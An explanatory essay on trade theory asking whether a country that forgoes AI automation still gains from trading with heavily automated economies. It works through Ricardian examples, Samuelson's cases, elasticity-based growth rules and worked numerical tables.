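# Does an economy that forgoes AI automation still gain from trading with automated economies?

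## What the question asks and the trade theory behind it

International trade lets people consume goods made with methods that their own country does not use. Suppose a country keeps artificial intelligence and robots out of its farms, factories and offices but continues to trade openly with partners that automate heavily and grow very fast. Its people can still buy what the automated economies make, probably at falling prices. Whether this makes them richer depends on what they sell in return and how its price changes.

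Restraint here means that the country does not automate its own production. It still imports freely from countries that do, so it is far from autarky, in which a country does not trade at all. Costinot and Werning (2026), in *Should We Tax Trade?*, name efficiency and redistribution as general reasons why a society might limit a technology, including robots and AI.

Importing and automating are harder to tell apart in services. A company that buys a finished audit from a foreign firm is importing, even if an AI system did all the work. If it rents the same system and runs it in its own accounts department, it has automated, even though the software is still foreign. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026), a study by economists at the OECD and Harvard, makes a similar distinction. In its model, AI raises productivity where firms use it, wherever it comes from. The study also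 simulates the case considered here, in which one country does not adopt AI and all the others do.

Research on AI and trade is recent. Goldfarb and Trefler (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and International Trade*, still described research on AI as largely uninformed about the international side. But the trade theory that applies is much older, because for a trading partner, AI is one more reason foreigners have become more productive.

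### Income, prices and comparative advantage

The measure of absolute welfare used here is real income, which is what a country's income can buy after price changes. Real GDP, by contrast, tracks the volume a country produces. A country that produces exactly what it did last year gets richer if its imports halve in price. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis captures this gain with a variant of GDP that adjusts exports and imports for the prices of what Americans purchase instead of what they produce (*Command-basis gross domestic product*).

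The link between the two measures is the terms of trade, the price of a country's exports divided by the price of its imports. When export prices rise faster than import prices, the same exports buy more imports, according to the OECD's *Terms of trade*. Setting aside any other progress, a restraining country's production methods stay the same and the volume it can produce hardly changes, so automation abroad affects its real income mainly by changing the prices at which it trades.

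For large economies those price changes have mattered little in the past. Krugman (1994), in *Competitiveness*, compared American output per hour with the purchasing power of that output. From 1959 to 1973 output per hour grew 1.85 percent a year and its purchasing power grew 1.87 percent. From 1973 to 1990 they grew 0.73 and 0.65 percent a year, so worsening terms of trade slowed the growth of purchasing power by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. Exports were only about 10 percent of the value the American economy produced, and a small country that depends on exports is more exposed to such changes.

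What a country exports depends on comparative advantage, which is the ability to make a good while giving up less of other goods than a trading partner would. In Ricardo's (1817) classic example, from the chapter *On Foreign Trade*, England needs the labour of 100 men for a year to make a quantity of cloth and 120 to make a quantity of wine. Portugal needs only 90 for the cloth and 80 for the wine. Portugal still gains by trading its wine for England's cloth, because the wine takes the labour of 80 men and making the cloth at home would take 90. England also gains, because it gets the wine for the labour of 100 men instead of 120.

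### Machines and food

The same logic holds when the productivity gap is enormous. Suppose an hour of work in the restraining country, "home", makes either 1 machine or 1 unit of food, while an hour in the automated economy makes either 100 machines or 10 units of food. The automated economy is then ten times as productive as home in food and a hundred times as productive in machines.

To grow one more unit of food, however, the automated economy must take a tenth of an hour away from making machines, so it gives up 10 machines, while home gives up only 1. Home therefore has the comparative advantage in food, and both economies gain from trade at any price between 1 and 10 machines per unit of food. At a price of 4, home gets 4 machines for an hour of farm work, instead of the 1 it could have built in that time. The automated economy gets a unit of food for 4 machines, instead of giving up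 10 to grow it.

The price within that range depends largely on the relative size of the two economies. If the automated economy is very large, home can supply only a small part of the food it needs, so it must keep growing most of its own. As long as the automated economy makes both goods, an extra unit of food is worth 10 machines to it, and competition among its buyers pushes the price home receives close to 10. The small country therefore gets nearly all the gain. Samuelson (2004), in *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists*, points out that in his two-country example a smaller Chinese population would raise Chinese income per head and shrink the American gain from trade.

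Putting a number on home's gain requires some way of adding machines to food. Samuelson's method works well here: if people always spend half their income on each good, the square root of the two quantities multiplied together is an exact index of real income. Take 100 hours of work. Without trade, home splits them evenly and has 50 machines and 50 units of food, an index of 50. With trade at a price of *p* machines per unit of food, it grows 100 units of food, eats 50 and sells 50 for 50*p* machines. The index becomes

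$$\sqrt{50 \times 50p} = 50\sqrt{p}$$

At *p* = 1, Home's real income is still 50, so trade brings no gain. At *p* = 10, it is about 158, roughly triple, even though Home's production methods have not changed.

Mill argues in *The Principles of Political Economy* that an import costs a country whatever it costs to produce the export that pays for it. At a price of 10, home gets a machine for six minutes of farm work, down from an hour without trade. The machine takes the automated economy only 36 seconds of labour to make, but home can't buy at that rate. Costinot and Werning treat the opening of trade as a form of technological progress, because imports give a country a second way of obtaining a good and it can use whichever is cheaper. Ricardo had already observed that a saving from cheap foreign goods benefits the buyer as much as the same saving from machinery. A country that refuses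 automation at home therefore still gets some of its benefits through the goods it imports.

Some goods and services cannot be imported because people must produce them where others use them. These nontraded goods include haircuts, housing and most care. *The Muddles over Outsourcing*, by Bhagwati, Panagariya and Srinivasan, cites a 2003 estimate that about 70 percent of American jobs were in services that need the customer and the provider in the same place. Cheaper imported machines do not reduce the time a home carer must spend with a client, so the larger the share of spending that goes to nontraded goods, the smaller the gain from any given fall in import prices.

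### Gains from trade and gains from a partner's growth

The example shows that a country is better off trading than in autarky. The reasoning applies quite generally, because a country that may trade can still do everything it could do alone, and an extra option does no harm if the country uses it well. According to Costinot and Werning, using it well requires markets to steer production efficiently, which pollution, monopoly and similar problems can prevent. The claim concerns a country's total income and does not settle who receives it.

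People often pair this claim with a different one, that a country gains when its trading partner becomes more productive. The machines-and-food example cannot support that second claim because it does not specify what the partner could make, or what it paid for food, before it automated. If the partner used to pay more than 10 machines, its automation would have made home worse off than before, though still better off than without trade. Filippucci and colleagues hold trade open and ask what AI adds, and they note that their study does not compare trade with autarky.

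Samuelson wrote his article because he thought prominent economists were blurring this point when they answered worries about the rise of China and India with the law of comparative advantage. He replies with an example in which the United States has 100 workers and China has 1,000. An American worker can make 2 units of good 1 or 0.5 units of good 2, while a Chinese worker can make 0.05 units of good 1 or 0.2 units of good 2. When trade opens, the United States specialises in good 1 and China in good 2, and real income doubles in both countries. Samuelson then raises Chinese productivity sharply in one good at a time.

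| Situation | US real income per head | Chinese real income per head |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Trade | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Trade, after China becomes 4 times better at good 2, its own export | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| Trade, after China becomes 16 times better at good 1, the American export | 0.5 | 0.20 |

China's own gain is the same in the last two rows, but American income doubles in one and halves in the other, even though nothing has changed in the United States. When China improves at good 2, Americans buy their imports more cheaply. When it improves at good 1, the relative cost of the two goods becomes the same in both countries, so they have no reason to trade. The United States then loses its entire gain from trade and has only what it could make alone. In the table, trade never leaves a country worse off than autarky.

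Samuelson admitted that he chose these numbers for drama. He doubted that foreign inventions would keep hitting a country's exports one after another, and he did not conclude that tariffs were the answer. Bhagwati and colleagues were far less worried about outsourcing, but they agree that a further change abroad can help or hurt a country, even though either form of trade in their analysis is better than no trade. They credit the economist Harry Johnson with the first formal demonstrations of this result, in the 1950s, when Europeans worried about American growth. In Johnson's model, American growth in the goods America exported helped Europe, and growth in the goods it imported hurt Europe.

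Even Ricardo's chapter includes a case where a country loses from its trading partner's progress. If England discovers a better way of making wine, it may stop buying wine from Portugal, and Portugal then stops importing English cloth. Portugal now has to use 90 men to make cloth that it used to get for the labour of 80, even though its own circumstances have not changed.

How strongly prices react to a partner's progress depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio of quantities bought for each 1 percent change in the ratio of prices. A high σ means buyers switch readily between the two countries' goods when relative prices change. If people always spend half their income on each good, σ equals 1, and China's fourfold increase in the supply of good 2 cuts that good's relative price to a quarter. Samuelson also works out a case equivalent to σ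 = ½, in which buyers are less willing to switch. The price then falls to a sixteenth, so China ends up poorer than before its own invention and the United States gains even more.

### Three comparisons

Autarky is a poor benchmark for a country that already trades and plans to continue. Its citizens are more likely to use one of three others.

People in a country that forgoes automation can compare their real income with what it was before their trading partners automated. Answering this absolute question requires figures from before and after the change, as in Samuelson's table. They can also compare their income with what the country would have earned by adopting automation itself; the difference is the forgone income. Or they can compare the country's income or capability with that of other countries. This is its relative position, and the country's power partly depends on it.

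These comparisons can give very different answers about the same country at the same moment. Suppose the automated economy was once identical to home, so that the two had nothing to gain by trading. Home's index was then 50, and after its partner's automation it is about 158, three times its past level. If home had automated too and matched its partner hour for hour, the index would be about 1,580, so it is forgoing nine-tenths of what it could have had. And it has gone from being its partner's equal to earning a tenth as much per hour. (Forgone income and the gap to the partner come out the same size here only because the example assumes that home could have copied its partner perfectly. A country that would have automated badly forgoes less, and trails its partner by just as much.)

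American history since 1945 shows a milder version. By Samuelson's figures, the United States produced almost half of the world's output at the end of the Second World War and perhaps a fifth to a quarter by the early 2000s. Americans did not become poorer in that time. Samuelson suspected that competition from countries catching up had slowed American growth, which would mean Americans were poorer than they might have been, though not because they had refused a technology. Krugman, looking at Japan's rise, accepted that countries which grow faster gain political rank and that countries are always rivals to some degree over status and power. But he argued that saying Japanese growth lowers American status is very different from saying it lowers the American standard of living.

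## How a partner's growth raises a non-adopter's income

In the machines-and-food example, home could sell a unit of food for close to 10 machines. Suppose further automation abroad raises factory output from 100 machines per hour of work to 1,000, while an hour of farm work there still yields 10 units of food. The automated economy must now give up 100 machines to grow one more unit of food, so home can get up to 100 machines for each unit it sells.

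Home's workers work just as they did before, but at a price of 100, their index of real income for 100 hours of work rises from about 158 to 50√100, or 500. They now need 36 seconds of farm work to buy a machine, down from six minutes.

The automated economy's own index, also for 100 hours of work, rises from about 1,580 to 5,000, the same factor of 3.2. Home's index grows as fast as its partner's, even though home has not automated, because foreign farms have not improved. As long as the automated economy grows some of its own food by the old methods, an hour of work there earns exactly ten times what an hour earns at home, however good its factories get.

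This case is close to the most favourable one for home. If foreign farm output had also risen tenfold, the price would have stayed at 10 machines and home would have gained nothing. AI may well raise productivity in every sector, in which case home can gain only by selling something the automated economies do not make.

### World growth divided by σ

Suppose home makes one good, such as a cheese, a mineral or a kind of holiday, and the rest of the world makes another. Everyone has the same tastes, trade is free, and the elasticity of substitution between the two goods is a constant σ. Home's output stays fixed while foreign output grows.

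Since the quantities are given, the price has to move until buyers want exactly what the two economies produce. By the definition of σ, a 1 percent rise in the relative price of home's good makes buyers cut its relative quantity by σ percent. Turned round, a 1 percent rise in foreign output relative to home's output raises the relative price of home's good by 1/σ percent. With *q* for quantities, *p* for prices, and *H* and *F* for home and foreign, this is (leaving out a constant for tastes)

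$$\frac{p_H}{p_F} = \left(\frac{q_F}{q_H}\right)^{1/\sigma}$$

The left side is home's terms of trade. To get from there to real income, the price of home's good has to be set against everything home buys, including its own good. Call the combination of both goods that people consume a basket, with price *P*, and let *Y* be the number of baskets the world's output amounts to, which is world real income. When σ is constant, the price of home's good in baskets follows the same rule as before:

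$$\frac{p_H}{P} = \left(\frac{Y}{q_H}\right)^{1/\sigma}$$

Home's real income is this price multiplied by the quantity home sells:

$$y_H = \frac{p_H}{P}\,q_H = Y^{1/\sigma}\,q_H^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

Home's output does not change, so the last factor is constant, and home's real income grows at 1/σ times the growth rate of *Y*. *The World Income Distribution* (Acemoglu and Ventura, 2002) gives the same expression in a footnote, with a country's capital in place of its output.

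We can check this against Samuelson's table, where σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two goods, is 1. China's progress in its own export doubled incomes in both countries, so home grew as fast as the world. If the goods are perfect substitutes, σ is infinite and home gains nothing. If σ is below 1, home grows faster than the world, but Acemoglu and Ventura exclude this case by assuming an elasticity above 1.

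If the world economy grows 18 percent a year, with continuous compounding, the rule gives these results:

| σ | Home's growth per year | Home's real income after 25 years | World real income after 25 years | Fall in home's share of world income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 9.5 times | 90 times | 9.5-fold |
| 4 | 4.5% | 3.1 times | 90 times | 29-fold |
| 10 | 1.8% | 1.6 times | 90 times | 57-fold |

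Even the growth in the middle row is fast by historical standards. World income per head grew 2.93 percent a year from 1950 to 1973, which *A Global View of Economic Growth* (Ventura 2005) calls unprecedented, and 1.33 percent a year over the following quarter-century. Home would grow faster than the 1950 to 1973 rate for 25 years without improving any of its own methods. Its share of the world economy would also fall to about a twenty-ninth of what it was, which would affect its power more than its living standards.

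### Where the 18 percent comes from

The growth rate is an assumption. It comes from a simulation in Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), in which machines eventually do every task. Output is then proportional to the stock of machines, and a shortage of workers no longer holds it back. Growth settles at

$$g = \frac{A-\rho-\delta}{\eta} = \frac{0.50-0.04-0.10}{2} = 0.18$$

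*A* is the output that a unit of capital produces in a year, δ is the fraction of capital that wears out, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and a higher η makes them less willing to delay consumption. These parameter values imply that the economy reinvests 56 percent of its output. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) uses the same 18 percent in a calculator for developing countries and describes it as a published benchmark rather than an empirical estimate or a precise forecast.

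Partial automation raises growth much less. By Latham-Proença's interpolation, growth reaches 12.1 percent if machines take over three-quarters of the tasks that people still do, and 7.7 percent if they take over half. At σ = 4, a restraining economy would then grow about 3 percent a year in the first case and 1.9 percent in the second. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, September 2026) presents three scenarios for the years to 2030, without probabilities. American GDP growth reaches 15 percent a year only in the scenario labeled extreme, where AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth.

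On the other hand, Trammell and Korinek's review *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* concludes that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate, even if research is not automated. So 18 percent is a reasonable growth rate to use when asking how trade affects a non-adopter in a world of very fast growth. Anyone who expects slower growth can divide a lower rate by σ.

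Korinek and Suh also add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, to their model. Growth then ends, because each extra machine has less of the resource to work with and further investment eventually stops being worthwhile. But the resource earns a constant share of output for as long as growth lasts. A restraining country that lived off selling minerals would therefore be in the same position as in the σ = 1 case, and would keep pace with the automated economies until they all slowed down.

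### Why trade can hold incomes together

With fixed output and σ above 1, home gets richer but falls further behind its partner every year. In Acemoglu and Ventura's model, by contrast, trade alone brings all countries to the same long-run growth rate, even if technology never spreads between them.

Acemoglu and Ventura set out to explain why the spread of incomes across countries hardly changed between 1960 and 1990, even though the richest countries had incomes more than 30 times those of the poorest. The usual explanations were that all countries eventually share in new technology, or that investment yields less and less as a country accumulates capital. Their basic model leaves out both. In it, capital is the only input and an extra machine always adds the same output, so a country that didn't trade would grow faster than its neighbours forever if it saved more.

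Trade stops this from happening. Each country makes its own set of products, so one that builds up capital quickly sells more and more of the same things, and their prices fall. A new machine there still produces as much as the last one, but its output is worth less, so investment slows. In countries that build up capital slowly, products become relatively scarce and sell for higher prices, so machines earn more and investment rises. This continues until all countries grow at the same rate. High savers remain richer, but the gap stops widening. Any amount of trade is enough for this, although the less countries trade, the larger the gaps they end up with.

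The growth-over-σ rule contains the price changes but leaves out the investment that follows from them. A restraining country can refuse AI and still buy tractors, and with better export prices it would buy more of them. How much this helps depends on how far extra equipment raises output when the number of workers stays the same. Suppose 1 percent more capital raises output by α percent, and capital grows in step with income. Putting this into the expression for home's real income gives

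$$g_H = \frac{g}{\sigma-\alpha(\sigma-1)}$$

With α = 0, this is the old rule. With α = 1, as in Acemoglu and Ventura's model, home grows as fast as the world. But α = 1 means capital can expand output indefinitely without more workers, which is largely what full automation would provide. Without full automation, a value near one-third is more realistic, because capital receives about a third of national income in rich countries. At σ = 4 and 18 percent world growth, ordinary investment then raises home growth from 4.5 to 6 percent a year, still well below the world rate.

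### The evidence on export prices

If Acemoglu and Ventura are right, countries that accumulate capital quickly should see their export prices fall relative to their import prices. They found no such relationship in the raw data for 1965 to 1985. They argue that this is because countries grow for different reasons. A country that grows by making better or newer products can charge more for them, which hides the price falls in countries that grow by making more of the same products.

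To isolate growth of the second sort, they used the fact that countries that start out poor for their levels of schooling and health tend to build up capital faster. For each of 79 countries, they predicted how much growth came from a low starting income and compared it with the change in the terms of trade. Each extra percentage point of annual growth went with a fall of about 0.6 points a year in the terms of trade, which implies an elasticity of about 2.6. Korea, Taiwan, Thailand and the Philippines were among the countries with fast predicted growth and worsening terms of trade.

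The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.27, and it is no longer significant at the 5 percent level when the five oil exporters are left out. Acemoglu and Ventura call the evidence preliminary and urge caution, given the small number of countries and the usual problems of comparing them.

Rich countries' exports look expensive partly because they are better, which affects all such comparisons. Feenstra and Romalis (2014), in *International Prices and Endogenous Quality*, later addressed this problem by estimating the quality of traded goods for 185 countries from 1984 to 2011 and removing its effect from prices. They were surprised to find that richer countries then had worse terms of trade. This pattern fits Acemoglu and Ventura's model but only weakly supports their mechanism, because Feenstra and Romalis trace much of it to imports. Poorer countries pay less for goods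 of a given quality, partly because only the more efficient foreign firms find it worthwhile to sell to small markets.

### What automation could change

Acemoglu and Ventura note that their result depends partly on countries making different products, an assumption that automation could weaken. If automated factories could closely copy whatever home exports, σ would be very high and home would gain almost nothing.

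A country's range of products must also not grow in proportion to its income. If it did, the country could expand by adding products without making more of each one, and its export prices need not fall. In an extended version of the model, Acemoglu and Ventura show why the range might stay constant. Each product needs a worker to run its production, however much is made. Wages rise in step with the country's income, so a new product costs proportionally more to launch and the number of products stays the same.

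That reasoning assumes that labour is scarce. If machines can launch and run a new product line, its cost need not rise with income, and the range of products can widen as fast as the economy grows. If wages are still part of the cost, the range grows more slowly than income, and the economy's export prices keep falling, but by less. Home would gain in either case. With a constant σ, buyers value variety, so home would benefit from the wider choice of goods its export earnings could buy, even if official price statistics showed no improvement in its terms of trade. But if the range kept pace with growth, falling export prices would no longer slow the fast-growing economies, which removes the reason to expect trade to keep countries' incomes from drifting apart.

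### Nontraded goods and trade costs

So far we have assumed that every good can cross a border at no cost. In practice, imports are only part of what people buy, which limits the gain from cheaper imports. Suppose imports always take the same share *m* of spending, while home's export earnings and domestic prices stay the same. If import prices fall to a tenth of their former level, real income rises by a factor of 10 to the power *m*. Real income roughly doubles if *m* is 30 percent, but rises by only 41 percent if *m* is 15 percent. At 15 percent, import prices would have to fall to a hundredth of their former level for real income to double.

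Constant shares mean that people respond to a tenfold price fall by buying ten times as much. They might do that with computing power, but they would hardly buy ten times as many shoes. At the opposite extreme, if people want imported goods and local services in fixed proportions, even free imports could raise real income by only 43 percent if imports started at 30 percent of spending, and by 18 percent if they started at 15 percent, because people would still have to pay for everything else.

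The same limit applies to the growth rates in the table above. Acemoglu and Ventura assume that traded products make up only about 30 percent of what a country uses, roughly the ratio of exports to income in rich economies other than the United States and Japan. Suppose world growth of 18 percent and σ = 4 raise home's earnings, counted in traded goods, by 4.5 percent a year. Home's hairdressers and carers earn more too, but they serve no more customers than before, so their prices also rise by 4.5 percent a year. Only traded goods, which make up 30 percent of spending, become cheaper relative to earnings. Real income therefore grows by 0.3 times 4.5, or 1.35 percent a year, and after 25 years it is 1.4 times its starting level instead of three times. At σ = 2 it roughly doubles over the same period, and at σ = 10 it rises by 14 percent.

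This correction matters as much as σ does. It also depends on what counts as tradable, which has changed a great deal. Ventura shows that world trade grew about four times as much as world income between 1870 and 1998. AI could move more services across borders, since a foreign system can prepare accounts or teach a language from anywhere. A restraining country that lets its citizens buy these services from abroad would have a larger traded share and a larger gain than one that treats buying them as automation.

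Shipping, ports, warehouses and shops add a further cost between the foreign factory and the buyer. If this cost is a constant fraction of the factory price, the buyer's price falls by the same percentage as the factory price. But much of the cost is for local work, and that part does not fall with the factory price. Suppose a machine sells for 100, of which 50 pays the factory and 50 pays drivers, dockers and shop staff at home. If the factory price falls by 90 percent, the buyer pays 55, a fall of only 45 percent. A country that also keeps automation out of its ports and lorries will keep paying the 50 in local costs.

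### Measuring the gain from spending shares

Import prices are hard to measure, especially when quality changes as fast as it does in computing, but we can infer much of the same information from people's spending. If buyers shift strongly towards foreign goods, those goods must have become cheaper or better, and we can work out by how much if we know how sensitive buyers are to price.

Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, turned this idea into a formula with two inputs. The domestic expenditure share, λ, is the fraction of a country's spending that goes to its own products. The trade elasticity, written θ here, is the percentage by which imports fall, relative to purchases of domestic goods, when the cost of importing rises 1 percent. In the simplest model, where each country makes its own distinct good, θ equals σ − 1.

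The derivation takes three steps. A small fall in the price of one country's goods raises home's real income by the size of the fall times that country's share in home's spending. The size of the fall can be read off from the shift in spending: if θ is 4 and imports from that country rise 8 percent relative to domestic purchases, their relative price must have fallen 2 percent. Adding this up over all suppliers, the import shares cancel out, because all the shares sum to one, and only the domestic share remains:

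$$\frac{W'}{W} = \left(\frac{\lambda'}{\lambda}\right)^{-1/\theta}$$

*W* is real income, and the primes mark values after the change abroad. If a country spends 80 percent of its income on its own products before its partners automate and 40 percent afterwards, λ halves. With θ = 4, real income is multiplied by 0.5 to the power of minus one quarter, or about 1.19, a gain of 19 percent. The gain is small relative to the shift in spending because buyers switch suppliers readily at this value of θ, so even a moderate price advantage draws them abroad.

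Arkolakis and colleagues used the formula to estimate how much the United States gains from all its trade. In 2000, imports were 7 percent of American spending, so λ was 0.93. Under autarky it would be 1. With elasticities between 5 and 10, the range in the studies they relied on, ending trade would have lowered real income by 0.7 to 1.4 percent.

The formula also agrees with the growth-over-σ rule. When trade is free and tastes are the same everywhere, the share of home's spending that goes to its own products equals its share of world income. At σ = 4, that share fell 29-fold in 25 years. θ is then 3, so the formula gives an income multiple of the cube root of 29, or 3.1, which matches the table. For a country's income to triple in this way, nearly all of its spending has to move to imports. A country that starts with λ at 0.8 would have to end near 0.03, which is impossible if most of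 its spending goes on local services.

For the simple formula to hold, trade must balance, labour must be the only factor of production, profits must be a constant share of revenue, and θ must be the same for all suppliers. The change must also come entirely from abroad and leave home's workforce and its ability to supply its own market unchanged. A country that keeps its own methods fixed while its partners automate comes unusually close to meeting that last condition. The simple formula no longer holds with several sectors or with trade in parts and materials, though Arkolakis and colleagues derive versions that do. They also warn that the formula is better suited to analysing past changes than predicting future ones, because applying it requires knowing the new λ.

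### How large the elasticities are

Both rules make the gain depend on how easily buyers switch suppliers, and economists disagree about the size of this trade elasticity. Boehm, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar (2023), in *The Long and Short (Run) of Trade Elasticities*, argue that the conventional estimates, between 3 and 7, are too high. They point out that comparing countries at one point in time can mislead, because a government may set low tariffs on goods its people already like to import. Tariffs can also respond to trade, as when a surge of imports leads producers to lobby for protection.

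Boehm and colleagues avoid this problem by using a World Trade Organization rule that a country changing its standard tariff must change it for all members that lack a special agreement. A government usually has its main suppliers in mind, so the change is close to random for minor suppliers. The study compares these minor suppliers with exporters whose trade agreements shielded them from the change, using data on 183 economies and more than 5,000 product categories from 1995 to 2018. For each 1 percent of added tariff, trade fell 0.76 percent in the short run and about 2 percent in the long run, which took seven to ten years to reach. These figures exclude tariff payments. Adjusted for use in the λ formula, the long-run elasticity is about 1, which makes the gains from trade five to six times as large as an elasticity of 5 would.

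Other recent work falls between this and the older consensus. *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization* (2025) estimates a long-run trade elasticity of 3, which implies a σ of about 4. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) uses separate estimates for each goods industry but has to assume a value of 1.5 for services, which it treats as open to variation. The weak evidence on services matters because AI may change trade most there.

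The table converts these values using σ = θ + 1, which holds when each country makes its own distinct good. In some other trade models, θ and σ are unrelated. The growth rates assume that the world grows 18 percent a year and that all goods are traded. The last column repeats the case in which λ falls by half.

| Source | θ | σ | Home's growth per year | Gain if λ halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm and colleagues, adjusted long run | 1 | 2 | 9% | 100% |
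| *Economic Power in International Trade*, assumption for services | 1.5 | 2.5 | 7.2% | 59% |
| Acemoglu and Ventura | 1.6 | 2.6 | 6.9% | 54% |
| *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization* | 3 | 4 | 4.5% | 26% |
| Older range used by Arkolakis and colleagues | 5 to 10 | 6 to 11 | 3.0% to 1.6% | 15% to 7% |

An average elasticity for all trade may not describe a particular country well. Boehm and colleagues find long-run elasticities from 0.75 to 5 across 11 broad groups of goods, and *Leveraging US Commercial Adjustments* (2026), a study of tariff changes, also reports wide differences between sectors. The relevant elasticity for a restraining economy is that of its own exports. A country whose exports are hard to replace could gain several times as much as one whose exports have ready alternatives. All these estimates come from ordinary changes in tariffs, among suppliers using broadly similar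 methods. If automation makes foreign products easier to imitate, the elasticities will rise.

Home's income grows faster at first, because buyers need years to find new suppliers and until then behave as if σ were low. *Economic Power in International Trade* takes the short-run trade elasticity to be 0.38 of the long-run one, a rule of thumb based on Boehm and colleagues' estimates. If the long-run σ is 4, the short-run value is then about 2.1. With the world economy growing 18 percent a year, home's income would at first grow more than 8 percent a year instead of 4.5. The world economy would be between 3.5 and 6 times its original size by the time trade had fully adjusted.

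## When a partner's growth lowers a non-adopter's income

In the machines-and-food example, home gained because foreign factories improved while foreign farms stood still. To see what happens when farms improve too, let an hour of work in the automated economy make *a* machines or *f* units of food. As long as that economy is very large and still grows some of its own food, home can sell a unit of food for *a*/*f* machines. Home's index of real income for 100 hours of work is then

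$$50\sqrt{a/f}$$

so only the ratio of the two foreign outputs matters to home. The starting index of 158 comes from *a* = 100 and *f* = 10.

Suppose the automated economy now brings robots to its farms, and an hour of work there grows 100 units of food instead of 10. Both countries then give up 1 machine to grow each unit of food, so they have no reason to trade. The price home can get for a unit of food falls from 10 machines to 1, and its real income index falls to the level it could reach alone. That is a drop from 158 to 50, or more than two-thirds, though home's own methods haven't changed.

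If factories and farms both improve tenfold, *a*/*f* is still 10. The automated economy becomes ten times richer, and home gains nothing.

| Foreign output per hour | What home sells | Price home gets | Home's index | Foreign index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 machines or 10 food | Food | 10 machines | 158 | 1,580 |
| 1,000 machines or 10 food | Food | 100 machines | 500 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 machines or 100 food | Food | 10 machines | 158 | 15,800 |
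| 100 machines or 40 food | Food | 2.5 machines | 79 | 3,160 |
| 100 machines or 100 food | Nothing | No trade | 50 | 5,000 |
| 100 machines or 1,000 food | Machines | 10 food | 158 | 15,800 |

In the last row, home has recovered. Foreign farms have improved so much that an hour spent building machines abroad now means giving up much more food. Home therefore has the comparative advantage in machines, even though it builds them at a hundredth of the foreign speed.

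Ruffin and Jones (2007), in *International Technology Transfer*, found this kind of reversal in a case where a country's best technology leaks abroad. In their numerical example, the foreign country cuts the labour it needs to make home's export from 6 units to 1, the same as at home. Home's export industry disappears, but its workers move to the other good, and its gain over autarky rises from 9.5 to 100 percent. They point out that this can happen only if home was also better at making the other good, because foreigners in their model copy home's methods and cannot surpass them. An automating partner is not limited to home's methods, so the reversal can come even for a country that is behind in everything. *Can Productivity Progress in China hurt the US?*, an extension of Samuelson's example, also concludes that continued growth abroad is likely to benefit every trading country in the long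 run, though this does not settle how long home would spend near the bottom of the table.

### Why equal progress brings home nothing

The growth-over-σ rule assumed that home sells something only it makes, such as a cheese, which becomes scarcer as other countries grow. But the automated economy grows most of its own food, so it will pay home no more than that food costs to grow. If its factories and farms improve equally, that cost stays at 10 machines. Buyers treat home's food and their own as perfect substitutes, so σ between them is infinite and 1/σ is zero.

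With a smaller partner, the outcome is a mixture of the two results. Suppose the automated economy has only one worker for every fifty at home. If it makes only machines, it can offer 2 for each unit of food that home can grow, so the price of food is 2 machines and home's index is 71. After tenfold progress in both industries, it could offer 20 machines per unit of food, but it will not give more than 10, because it can grow a unit of food itself by making 10 fewer machines. Home's index rises to 158 and stays there however much more its partner grows.

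Yang (2009), in *Three Essays on the Effects and the Strategy of Technology Improvements*, covers the possible cases for two countries that always split their spending between two goods in the same proportions. If each country makes only the good it exports, equal progress in both of the partner's industries helps home. If the partner progresses only in the good home exports, home is unaffected until the partner becomes productive enough to start making that good. If the partner is large enough that it already makes both goods, equal progress in both has no effect on home, and progress only in the good home exports hurts home.

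In *An inaugural conjecture*, Kemp (2009) recalls an earlier proof that uniform growth benefits the trading partner if people in the growing country divide their spending in the same proportions at every income. But richer people usually spend a smaller share of their income on food. If people in the automated economies wanted less of what home sells as they grew richer, even uniform growth could lower home's income.

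### Hicks, Samuelson and the reply

This line of argument goes back to the early 1950s, when many countries had trouble earning enough dollars to pay for American goods. John Hicks took up the problem in his 1953 inaugural lecture, asking how rising American productivity affected Britain. He argued that growth in a country's export industries helps its trading partners, while growth in industries that compete with imports hurts them. Johnson soon put this distinction into a model. In *Hicks theorem*, Ju and Yang (2009) proved the result for two countries and two goods, though the harm need not follow if comparative advantage reverses.

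Hicks thought that American progress was strongly biased towards goods that replaced imports and so, in Johnson's summary, imposed a real loss on the rest of the world. However, MacDougall (1975), in *Notes on Professor Hicks's model of the dollar problem*, suggested that changes in the terms of trade might be rather unimportant in the long run, both for the United States and for the rest of the world as a whole.

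According to Yang, Hicks also thought that developing countries first improve what they export and later what they import, and he saw older examples in Britain's rise at the expense of Flemish and Italian centres. Yang found some support for this order in data on research spending by industry. If automation followed the same order, home's index would first rise from 158 to 500 as foreign factories improved, and then fall to 50 as foreign farms caught up. A restraining country that judged trade with automated economies by its first ten years could be badly misled.

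Samuelson's example of the United States and China depends on the same distinction between the two kinds of growth. He conceded that the harmful case, in which Chinese progress ends trade, might be "too clever by half", and he worked out a milder case in an appendix.

People in both countries now split their spending equally among three goods. The United States exports good 1, China exports good 2, and each makes half of the world's supply of good 3. China then doubles its productivity in good 3, which is just enough to end American production of it. World income rises 19 percent, but American income falls 20.6 percent, even though Americans import more than before.

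Americans lose because the price of good 2 rises, even though neither country has become better or worse at making it. Chinese workers have moved out of good 2 to make more of good 3, and American workers have moved out of good 3 to make more of good 1. Good 2 is now scarcer and good 1 more plentiful, so Americans pay twice as much for good 2. The loss doesn't show up in good 3, the industry that China took over, because Americans still give up the same amount of good 1 for a unit of it.

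Bhagwati and colleagues regarded Samuelson's result as a revival of Johnson's and doubted that it described outsourcing. They expected China and India to keep growing mainly in the simpler services they already exported, which would make American imports cheaper. Craig Barrett, the head of Intel, had warned that the two countries would soon have 300 million highly skilled workers. Bhagwati and colleagues found this almost ludicrous, because educating so many people would take decades. If China and India did reach American skill levels, Bhagwati and colleagues expected trade with them to become more like trade between rich countries, which sell each other different varieties of similar products.

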